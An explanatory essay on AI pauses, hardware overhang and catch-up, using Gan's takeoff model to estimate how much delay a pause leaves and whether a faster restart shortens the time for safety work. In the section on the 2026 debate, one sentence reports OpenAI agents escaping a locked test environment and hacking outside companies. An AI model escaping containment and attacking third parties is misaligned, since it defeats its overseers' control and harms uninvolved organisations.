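# Catch-up after an AI pause: how far hardware overhang offsets the cost of delay, and whether it adds risk

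## What a pause stops, what keeps growing, and how the delay is counted

An AI pause is a period in which developers deliberately hold the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems, the "frontier", at a fixed level. Calls for one go back at least to March 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Supporters want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. The main objection is that more advanced AI may bring new medicines and faster economic growth, and a pause would make people wait longer for them.

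A one-year pause in frontier AI development would delay AI's benefits by a full year if everything that feeds AI progress also stopped for that year. But chip factories might keep running and researchers might keep having ideas. Developers would then resume with better hardware and ideas than they had before the pause, and could progress faster. This would make the delay shorter than the pause, but it would also make the restart more abrupt and perhaps more dangerous.

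### Overhang, catch-up and residual delay

Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and power) that developers use to train, study and run AI models. Overhang is the gap between the capability developers could build with existing inputs and the capability they have built. Hardware overhang is the part of that gap due to chips, and algorithmic overhang is the part due to unused methods. Catch-up is progress after a pause that is faster than it would have been at the same capability level without the pause. Residual delay is the number of months by which the pause ends up delaying a given capability level. If a twelve-month pause makes a level arrive three months late, catch-up has recovered nine of the twelve months, so the recovered share is three quarters.

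The word "overhang" is older than the debate about pauses. In their 2012 essay *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang". If the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find while chips keep getting cheaper, a great deal of cheap hardware will be available when someone finds them. Nick Bostrom used the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one reason why the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it might be quick, since the first successful program could run at once in many copies or at high speed. In this scenario, hardware accumulates because the software is missing, not because anyone has paused development.

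In the debate about pauses, chips pile up because a rule keeps developers from using them. In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman relates overhang to how quickly leading laboratories could raise their systems' capabilities "if they wanted to and were allowed to", above all by training on more compute. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. Both meanings of overhang involve idle hardware, which a discovery brings into use in one case and the end of a pause in the other. A discovery can come at any time, but a pause ends when someone decides to lift it or defects from it, and governments can at least try to plan for that.

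A commenter under the post had another sense of overhang in mind. The commenter wrote that GPT-4 probably trained on about 10,000 graphics processors but could run on about eight. By that estimate, the machines used to train the model could run more than a thousand copies of it. This is close to Bostrom's worry, and it holds with or without a pause.

### What different pauses stop

People use "pause" for measures that have little in common. The nonprofit AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, lists many things a rule could target, including the supply of compute, the share of compute that goes to research, the use of AI systems as researchers, and public release. What keeps growing during a pause depends on which of these the rule targets.

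The narrowest kind of pause stops only the largest training runs. In a small example from November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Existing models stayed on sale, and the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Six weeks is 42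 days, so the delay in capabilities is roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the pause. The difference is hardly catch-up in the strict sense, since most of the work never stopped.

A rule with a shorter wait can cause a longer overall delay if the wait applies to each new model, because the delays add up. Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Lifland projects that if the company kept doing this until it had very capable AI, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

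A full pause stops all gains in frontier capability, both inside and outside the laboratories. The AI Futures Project describes a simple way to enforce one, which is to require companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers, running existing models and training no new ones. Any compute that customers did not want would sit idle. Even then, companies might stockpile data for later training runs, and their engineers would still find ways to run models more cheaply. The rule also would not prevent anyone from buying more compute.

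How much compute a company adds during a pause depends partly on its usual growth rate and partly on its incentive to keep buying. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute stock, as of 2025, at about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, a company that starts a pause with 100 units of compute has 220 after one year and 484 after two. However, a company that may not train new models has less reason to buy chips, and its investors have less reason to fund them. The continuation share is the fraction of its usual exponential growth rate that compute keeps during a pause. It is 1 in the example above and 0 if the stock doesn't grow. At one half, 100 units grow to about 148 in a year.

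A halt to chip production or to new data centres has nearly the opposite effect. Little new hardware overhang can build up, but research continues on the machines already installed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research, better software alone could plausibly make progress accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware. A freeze on chips therefore does not guarantee that capabilities stop improving. It also affects uses that nobody meant to stop. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, objects to a proposed ban on AI data centres because it would slow research and keep new AI resources from being used on other problems.

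A pause might stop developers from releasing models but not from building them. AI Impacts observes that developers would still learn how to build more powerful systems, to the extent that they learn from training rather than deployment. The public's benefits would stop growing while capabilities kept advancing. This creates no overhang as defined above, because the more capable models would already exist inside the company and could reach customers soon after the pause ended. Safety researchers might still get to study the new models if companies shared them, but society at large would have little chance to adjust before their release.

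### Two models of the restart

AI Impacts describes two simplified possibilities for what happens when a full pause ends. Progress may simply resume at its old rate, or there may be an underlying curve of progress that laboratories return to once they are free to. To compare the two, we can measure capability in months of ordinary progress, so that without a pause the frontier reaches level 12 after one year and level 24 after two. We assume a twelve-month pause that begins at month 0.

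If progress resumes at the old rate, the figures run as follows.

| Month | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level without the pause | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| Level with the pause | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

Level 12 arrives at month 24 instead of month 12, and level 24 at month 36 instead of month 24. Every level stays twelve months late, so the residual delay equals the length of the pause and the recovered share is zero.

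If progress returns to the old curve, the bottom line changes.

| Month | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level without the pause | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| Level with the pause | 0 | 0, then 12 | 18 | 24 | 36 |

When the pause ends, the frontier jumps from level 0 to level 12 and then continues on the path it would have followed without the pause. From level 12 upward, the residual delay is zero and the recovered share is one. The levels in between still arrive late. Level 6, for example, was due at month 6 but arrives at month 12, along with the other levels the pause held up.

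Stein-Perlman places the truth somewhere between these models but does not claim to know where. In one intermediate case, the frontier advances at twice its usual speed after the pause until it meets the old curve. It reaches level 12 at month 18, six months late, and level 24 at month 24, on time. The residual delay falls from twelve months at the start to zero, so it can only be stated for a particular level of capability.

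AI Impacts suggests judging which model is closer to reality by asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a system of that size in 2018, five years before its release. If it would have been only slightly weaker, progress comes mostly from compute, and a laboratory with new chips waiting could skip several steps at once. If it would have been much weaker, developers learned things in those five years that chips cannot replace, and catch-up depends on whether they would have kept learning such things during a pause.

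A burst of progress requires both the ability to return to the old curve and a rule that ends suddenly or is evaded. If a ceiling on training compute rises in small steps, the idle chips come into use gradually, and if it never lifts, the overhang is irrelevant. Whether progress resumes at the old rate or returns to the old curve also matters to individual companies. A leading laboratory that pauses alone for six months loses six months of its lead in the first case and wins it back in the second.

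### Counting the cost

The cost of delay is the sum, over time, of the benefits that would have existed without the pause minus the benefits that do exist with it. In symbols, with B₀(t) for the benefits in month t without the pause and B₁(t) for the benefits with it:

cost = Σₜ [B₀(t) − B₁(t)]

Whatever existing models would have contributed anyway appears in both terms and cancels out. What remains is the contribution of levels that arrive late.

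If each level of capability adds one unit of benefit a month from the moment it arrives, the shortfall from the twelve-month pause climbs steadily from 0 to 12 units a month over the first year. That is a loss of 72 units on any model of the restart. If progress then resumes at the old rate, the shortfall stays at 12 units a month, and the total loss after five years is 72 plus 48 times 12, or 648 units. If progress returns at once to the old curve, the total stays at 72. With the double-speed restart, the gap takes a second year to close, which adds another 72 units and brings the total to 144. The largest loss is nine times the smallest, even though the pause is the same length in all three cases.

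Multiplying each level's monthly benefit by its residual delay within the five years, then adding the products, gives the same totals. The length of a pause therefore doesn't determine by itself how much benefit is lost. The result also depends on the straight-line assumption. If later levels are worth far more than early ones, for example because one of them brings cures for common diseases, then delay at those levels accounts for most of the loss, and a catch-up that is complete by the time the frontier reaches them prevents nearly all of it. If the largest benefits come just beyond the level at which the pause began, catch-up happens too late to prevent much of the loss.

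B₁ could also grow during the pause. IFP argues that moving compute and talent from the riskiest research to running models and building applications might spread the benefits of AI more broadly than focusing entirely on internal research would. To the extent that this happened, an estimate of the cost of delay based on capability levels alone would be too high.

### The debate in 2026

AI companies brought these questions forward in the summer of 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported that Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios'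 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week later. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories, whose number later passed 1,300. The short letter, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that competitive pressure discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require,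 but they do not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, as Fortune (2026) noted in September. IFP complains, with some justice, that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he sees considerable harm in delay. Yet in the autumn, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if spent on safety work. That extra time is residual delay, the delay that remains after catch-up. If catch-up made up for most of a pause, most of the extra time would be lost too, although researchers would still have had the pause itself to work in. He does not favour a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part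 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. In July, the group had already proposed that the major powers delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The group acknowledges that a long international agreement could leave a large stock of compute that nobody uses for advancing capabilities, which it calls "dry tinder". If the agreement dissolved, that stock could enable a very fast burst of progress.

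Some writers expect that burst of catch-up to recover much of the lost time, so that a year's pause would delay AI's benefits by far less than a year. Others expect the overhang to make the restart more dangerous than steady progress would have been. Still others doubt that there would be much catch-up, in which case a pause would delay the benefits by nearly its full length and add little danger when it ends.

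## The view that catch-up returns much of the lost time

People who expect a large catch-up argue that after a year's pause, AI companies would make up much of the lost time by using the chips delivered during it. The companies would still have to do the research they put off, but they could do it faster with more machines.

In the strongest version of this view, capabilities return all the way to their previous trend. The essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes this with a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress, followed by extremely fast growth until capabilities have caught up. A commenter on another essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, thinks progress may catch up gradually and only in part after a temporary slowdown.

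People use catch-up to make two arguments against a pause. The 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause less helpful than it looks from the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful.

### How compute sets the speed of progress

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the argument a precise form. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one frontier laboratory during the takeoff period. This period begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Capability, written F, is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. It rises at the speed

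dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the laboratory's compute and x is the share used for capability research. φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with capability because better models do research faster. In the worked scenario, research at the final level is ten times as fast as at the Automated Coder level with the same compute. The exponent ε is 0.5, so a laboratory needs four times the research compute to double its research speed.

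Compute in the scenario doubles every 6 months, which makes research capacity, the term (xK)^ε, double every 12 months. Over a full-speed takeoff of 18 months, compute grows eightfold and research capacity 2.8-fold. Together with the tenfold gain in productivity, this makes research 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Most of the progress therefore comes late, with the frontier taking about 15 months to reach the halfway level and only 3 more to cover the rest.

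During a pause, research productivity stays flat because the models stop improving, but the stock of chips keeps growing. Those extra chips would probably matter a great deal once AI has automated coding. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), further improvements in coding then help less and less because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. A developer in that position would have more compute when the pause ended.

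### What a pause takes away

Gan's equation makes it possible to separate the research that each advance requires from the time it takes. Rearranged, it reads

dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt

The left side is the research needed for a small step in capability, which is the same whenever the laboratory takes the step. The right side is the research that the laboratory supplies in a short time. Since research capacity doubles every 12 months, it grows in proportion to e^(gt), where t is the number of months since the Automated Coder and g is (ln 2)/12, or about 0.058. The total research supplied by month t is then proportional to e^(gt) − 1. In these units, the laboratory has supplied 1 by month 12, 1.83 by month 18 and 3 by month 24, so it supplies twice as much research in the second year as in the first.

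A pause of d months that begins at month z removes what the laboratory would have supplied in those months:

C = e^(gz) × (e^(gd) − 1)

If a capability level was due at month t₀, it now arrives at month t₁, when the laboratory has made up the missing amount:

e^(gt₁) = e^(gt₀) + C

Research productivity cancels out of the formula. It determines when each level is due, but levels due on the same date in different versions of the model are delayed by the same amount. Using the formula therefore requires knowing how long the takeoff would have lasted, but not how much AI will speed up AI research.

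For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 1. Without the pause, the laboratory would have reached the final level at month 18, when e^(gt) is 2.83. With the pause, it reaches that level when e^(gt) is 3.83, at month 23.2, so the residual delay is 5.2 months. The laboratory loses one unit of research during the pause. It would have needed the whole first year to do that research, but by month 18 it works fast enough to do it in 5.2 months.

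Gan reports that figure. The remaining delays below are our own calculations with the same formula, rounded to a tenth of a month.

| Capability level | Due at month | Arrives at month | Residual delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new level | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| One quarter | 11.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Halfway | 15.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| Three quarters | 17.0 | 22.5 | 5.5 |
| Final level | 18.0 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

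The first improvement on the Automated Coder arrives a full year late because there has been no time to catch up. By the final level, catch-up has recovered 56 per cent of the lost year. Someone waiting for a treatment that only the most capable systems could discover would therefore wait about five extra months, while someone who needed only a slightly better model would wait a full extra year.

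This outcome lies between a restart at the old rate and an immediate return to the old curve. After the pause, the frontier still passes through every level in order, but each one faster than it would have without the pause. It moves twice as fast just after the Automated Coder and about 1.35 times as fast at the final level.

### Longer and later pauses

The same formula gives the delay of the final level for other pauses.

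| Length of pause (months) | Begins at month | Residual delay (months) | Months recovered | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 61% |
| 12 | 0 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 56% |
| 24 | 0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 48% |
| 60 | 0 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 28% |
| 12 | 6 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 42% |
| 12 | 12 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 23% |

Catch-up cannot recover more time than the remaining development would have taken. A laboratory that pauses at the start has 18 months of work left, so even if unlimited compute let it finish instantly after the pause, it would recover only 18 months. After a 60-month pause it recovers 17 months, little more than a quarter of the pause.

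In this model, the laboratory does not fully return to trend after a five-year ban, even though compute grows without interruption. On the old path it would have reached the final level at month 18, but at month 60 it is still at the starting level. Its compute has by then grown about a thousandfold, and it completes the takeoff in one month instead of 18. The takeoff lasts 11.2 months after a 12-month pause and 6.5 months after a 24-month pause. The time recovered exactly equals the reduction in the takeoff's length, so any catch-up means a faster takeoff. Whether the faster takeoff also raises the total risk is less clear, and in Gan's scenario it depends on when the pause begins.

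Short pauses recover a larger share of the lost time, but that share cannot exceed 65 per cent. A day of research at month 0 contributes about 35 per cent as much as a day at month 18, so even a one-day pause at the start delays reaching the final level by about a third of a day.

A later pause recovers less of the lost time because the laboratory stops research when it has more compute and fewer months left to catch up. At month 12 a lost day is already worth 71 per cent of a day at month 18. A year's pause at that point delays the final level by more than nine months. This is awkward for anyone who would rather wait until AI looks dangerous before pausing, because by then most of the period when a pause causes little delay has passed.

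The rule also works in the other direction. The takeoff period has not begun, and median forecasts within the AI Futures Project for the arrival of the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. If a 12-month pause began two years before that milestone, and compute and research followed the same pattern throughout, the Automated Coder would arrive about 3.9 months late and the final level about 1.5 months late. This assumes that compute doubles every six months for more than three and a half years, which would put heavy demands on chip factories and power grids. But it shows why people who think about the distant benefits of AI may believe an early pause would lose little time.

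Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, includes a long pause at a different point. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes it as a halt from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts. The scale used here ends at that level, so the 43 months in the table are not a forecast for Plan A. Progress beyond that level may take more or less than 18 months, and how much time catch-up can recover depends on how long it takes.

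### If compute grows more slowly during the pause

These figures all assume that the pause doesn't affect compute growth. Gan treats that growth as set outside the model, "whatever the rule", and lists this as a limitation. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress, including hardware. We can allow for this by lowering the continuation share, which is 1 when compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The results below are for a 12-month pause at the start, after which growth returns to its usual rate.

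| Continuation share | Compute at the restart (start = 1) | Residual delay at the final level (months) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 16% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 0% |

The middle row is easy to check. A year of growth at half the usual rate leaves the laboratory with as much compute as six months of growth at the full rate followed by six months of none. The six months without growth are lost entirely. The other six work like a 6-month pause with full growth, which loses 2.4 months, for a total of 8.4 months. At a continuation share of zero, the laboratory resumes with the compute it had at the beginning and follows the original path a year late.

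The delays depend on how much compute goes into capability research after the pause, so chips that serve customers or safety researchers do not count. Gan's laboratory devotes half its compute to capability research before the pause, and the 5.2-month delay applies only if it returns to that share. If it devoted only a quarter, it would have half as much research compute and reach the final level 8.4 months late, just as if its stock of chips had grown at half speed. With one eighth, it would follow the original path exactly 12 months late. Catch-up therefore depends on how the laboratory chooses, or is permitted, to use its chips, as well as on how many it has.

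Compute growth is also decisive in a quite different model, presented in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which studies the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The model assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the paper shows that task length must then grow in proportion to compute. When OpenAI's own projection replaces the past trend in compute, some delays are very large. For example, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability arrives seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. This figure is not comparable with those above, because the model excludes an acceleration driven by software alone and Gan's does not. But in both models, a pause that also stopped the growth of compute would leave developers with no extra compute to help them catch up.

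### Where the inputs come from

The 18-month takeoff is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Gan assumed the growth rate of compute, the exponent of 0.5, the tenfold gain in research productivity and the share of compute used for research (half). The last two do not affect how long the final level is delayed. Gan chose one more constant to make the path take 18 months, and describes the scenario as illustrative.

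A pause delays the final level least if AI was going to develop slowly anyway. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays that level by 8.1 months if the takeoff would have lasted 9 months, but by only 2.0 months if it would have lasted 36. Gan notes that the median forecasts of the takeoff's length published with the AI Futures Model range from 9 to 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecaster. According to the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), those forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so an ordinary path without a pause might be slower and leave more room for catch-up.

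The fastest companies have doubled their compute roughly every 6 months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, though another Epoch estimate for OpenAI is much lower, at about 2.2 times a year. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. With a nine-month doubling time, the residual delay of the 12-month pause rises from 5.2 months to 6.7, and with growth of 2.2 times a year it rises to 7.2. These slower rates weaken the case for catch-up but don't overturn it, because catch-up still recovers about five of the 12 months.

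### How strongly research responds to compute

The exponent of 0.5 is harder to check. A familiar reason in economics to expect a value below 1 is that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of AI research. Extra experiments presumably have diminishing returns too, since a laboratory with four times the compute will run its most promising experiments first and then add less promising ones.

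If we keep the takeoff at 18 months and compute doubling every six, a 12-month pause at the start has these effects:

| Exponent | Research capacity doubles every (months) | Residual delay at the final level (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 2.8 |

A higher exponent makes the extra chips more useful, so catch-up recovers more of the lost time. With an exponent of zero, compute would make no difference and the final level would arrive the full 12 months late.

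One published set of guesses points to the upper half of this range. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models research progress as a product of labour and compute, each with its own exponent. Kwa assumes the two exponents sum to between 0.8 and 1, with labour making up 12 to 35 per cent of the total. The exponent on compute is then between about 0.52 and 0.88, which in Gan's formula gives residual delays of 5.1 down to 3.2 months. Kwa calls the inputs "basically educated guesses", so they give the catch-up view some support but do not settle the question.

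The data are no clearer. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses figures from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. The main estimate finds that they are close substitutes, but another version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, finds that they can hardly replace each other at all. If the second result is right, no single exponent describes how extra compute affects research after a pause. More compute would speed up research almost in proportion while compute is scarce, but would add almost nothing once there was enough to test every worthwhile idea. A year's stockpile of chips might still be small enough to speed up research almost in proportion. A thousandfold stockpile seems very unlikely to do so, unless AI systems running on the same chips also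 supplied the ideas.

Catch-up could also be stronger than in Gan's model. The laboratory in that model does no capability research during the pause, so it returns with more chips but no better methods. If its researchers kept finding improvements on paper or in small experiments, it would also have an algorithmic overhang, and the residual delay would be shorter.

Besides speeding up research, the chips might also raise AI capability directly. In METR's model, the capability of the best AI depends on its physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. A developer whose compute had quadrupled could do a larger training run and get a more capable model even with the old software. Gan's model leaves out this jump at the restart. The jump would probably be smaller than the extra hardware alone would produce. As AI Impacts points out, a very large training run goes better if the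 developer has done one a tenth of the size a year earlier, and a pause would prevent that smaller run.

Training also takes time, which limits how far a laboratory can compress the remaining work. After a 12-month pause, Gan's laboratory crosses the upper half of the capability scale in 2.1 months, compared with 2.9 at full speed without a pause. It would have to train and test several generations of models in that time. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that very fast takeoffs became less likely when the AI Futures Project added to its own model the time needed to train models with improved methods. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allows a 25 per cent chance that unforeseen bottlenecks prevent a takeoff shorter than six months. A six-month minimum would not affect the 12-month pause, after which the takeoff lasts 11.2 months, but for the 60-month pause it would raise the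 residual delay from 43 months to 48.

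## The view that the overhang makes the restart more dangerous

In Gan's model, each month of delay that catch-up recovers shortens the takeoff period by a month. AI's benefits therefore arrive sooner, but some people count the shorter takeoff as a loss because researchers and governments would badly need time during it.

Gan's equation also shows which parts of the takeoff become shorter. We calculated the figures below for a pause at the start, with compute growing at its full rate throughout.

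| Length of pause (months) | Whole takeoff (months) | Upper half of the capability scale (days) | Last quarter (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 89 | 30 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 64 | 22 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 41 | 14 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 7 | 2.5 |

Nearly 90% of the time lost after a one-year pause comes from the lower half of the scale, where AI is weaker and presumably less dangerous. After a five-year pause, the last quarter of the scale, which ends with AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, takes two and a half days.

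### Less time for society to adapt

OpenAI raised the worry in February 2023, a month before the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman argued that the world would cope better if artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI generally smarter than humans, arrived gradually than if it arrived suddenly. He argued that a gradual arrival would let people and governments see what was happening, try the systems themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still fairly low.

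Altman then considered whether AGI would come soon or late, and whether the takeoff would be slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was soon and slow, partly because an early arrival would probably mean "less of a compute overhang". If developers waited ten years, they would have far better chips when they began, and progress could be much more abrupt. Altman was writing about timing in general, but the same reasoning applies to a pause. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang.

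In the discussion of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why someone worried about overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips, as Altman was doing. The question about Altman's motives is fair, but the argument could be right regardless of them.

Suppose a government needs six months to pass a law in response to a new capability. Without a pause, Gan's laboratory takes about 15 months to get from the Automated Coder to the halfway level, so the government could respond to an early problem well before then. After a five-year pause, the same step takes about three weeks, and the takeoff is over before the law passes. The government could use the five years to legislate in advance, but it would have to guess what the new models would do, and the public would have experienced only the old ones.

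### Less time to study each new model

Nora Belrose made a fuller case in September 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose argues that making AI safe depends on a feedback loop in which developers observe how a model behaves and correct it. The loop works best when each model is only modestly more powerful than the last, because developers can then use well-tested models to help with the new one. A pause would interfere with this loop because researchers could test their ideas only on existing models while it lasted, and would then have little time to find and correct faults in a rapid series of much stronger models. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from AI with unintended goals comes from such fast takeoffs.

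The essay on OpenAI's plans and Belrose's essay both assume that chips keep improving. Belrose observed that most pause proposals left out hardware research, which is politically hard to stop because chips have many other uses. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, AI systems would run 16 times as fast after ten years and 256 times as fast after twenty. In Gan's model, starting with 16 times as much compute cuts the takeoff from 18 months to 6.5, and starting with 256 times as much cuts it to just under two months.

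These figures account for better chips but not for companies buying more of them. Gan's laboratory gets better chips and also buys more of them, and its compute grows 16-fold in two years. An overhang that Belrose expected to take a decade could therefore build up during a much shorter pause if companies kept buying chips at their recent rate.

Belrose doubts that a government would lift the pause gradually, because countries outside the pause would keep developing AI, and as they caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume at once. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. If only one country paused, this pressure might therefore become intense within a year. Belrose adds that even with a gradual restart,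 the hardware that developers could legally use would improve faster than without a pause.

The campaign group PauseAI answers Belrose directly in *Mitigating pause failures*. The group calls overhang a serious concern but sees strong arguments that it is unlikely. It also wants to pause the relevant improvements in compute, and says that development should not resume until people know how to build safe AI. This reply works only if governments can hold the pause for that long. Belrose mostly worries about a pause that ends early because politicians lose patience or rivals catch up.

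A pause also gives safety researchers time, but whether they gain overall depends on which models they most need to study. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff, because the danger is greater then and more capable AI systems can help with safety research and governance. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study an AGI system instead of its weaker predecessors. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safety work needs enough time at each stage of development.

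In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start gives researchers 12 more months with the Automated Coder but 6.8 fewer with the models that follow it. The trade is a net loss if a month with the later models is worth more than about 1.8 months with the Automated Coder, which seems quite possible if Bostrom and the AI Futures Project are right about when safety research is most productive. For a 60-month pause, the threshold rises to about 3.5 months, because researchers gain 60 months and lose 17. But those 17 months are nearly all the time they would have had with the later models, and the last few weeks before a very powerful system arrives may be especially hard to replace.

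### Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists overhang among 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. He imagines that hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause and then produce an explosive advance, which is riskier than steady progress would have been. The world would also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern them.

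Much of the rest of the list is about politics. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warnings may lose credibility. Campaigning could radicalise some supporters, lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers, or draw governments' attention to the technology's strategic value and make them compete harder.

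Other risks come from the rules themselves. They might add bureaucracy without reducing the real risks, push development into less cooperative countries or, if they exempt national security, shift it towards the military. Parties to an international agreement might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that makes society more totalitarian, and a pause that governments present as brief might become permanent. Bostrom also mentions that a recession might make people more hostile to one another, and that people might be exposed for longer to existing dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

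He gives no probabilities, so the list does not show how much weight overhang deserves compared with, for example, a permanent ban. But some of the items would make an overhang more dangerous. If development continues in secret or in other countries, the pause is more likely to end suddenly.

Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, when he expects safety research to be most productive. A brief pause also leaves little time for chips to pile up. Under Gan's assumptions, six months of growth doubles a laboratory's compute but raises its research speed by only 41 per cent.

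### How fast a restart could be under Plan A

The danger looks much greater for a long agreement such as Plan A. In the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. The agreement stops software progress in about 2030 but allows compute to grow, so capabilities rise mainly through more hardware.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, fears what would happen if the agreement collapsed. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), he considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software and each improvement speeds up the next. He estimates how much faster idle compute would make this process.

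He begins with the growth of compute. According to the plan's supplement, the stock grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, for a total of 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold. Another year at the same rate and six years at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year add 1.9 more. The stock in 2040 is therefore about 10,000 times what it was in 2030.

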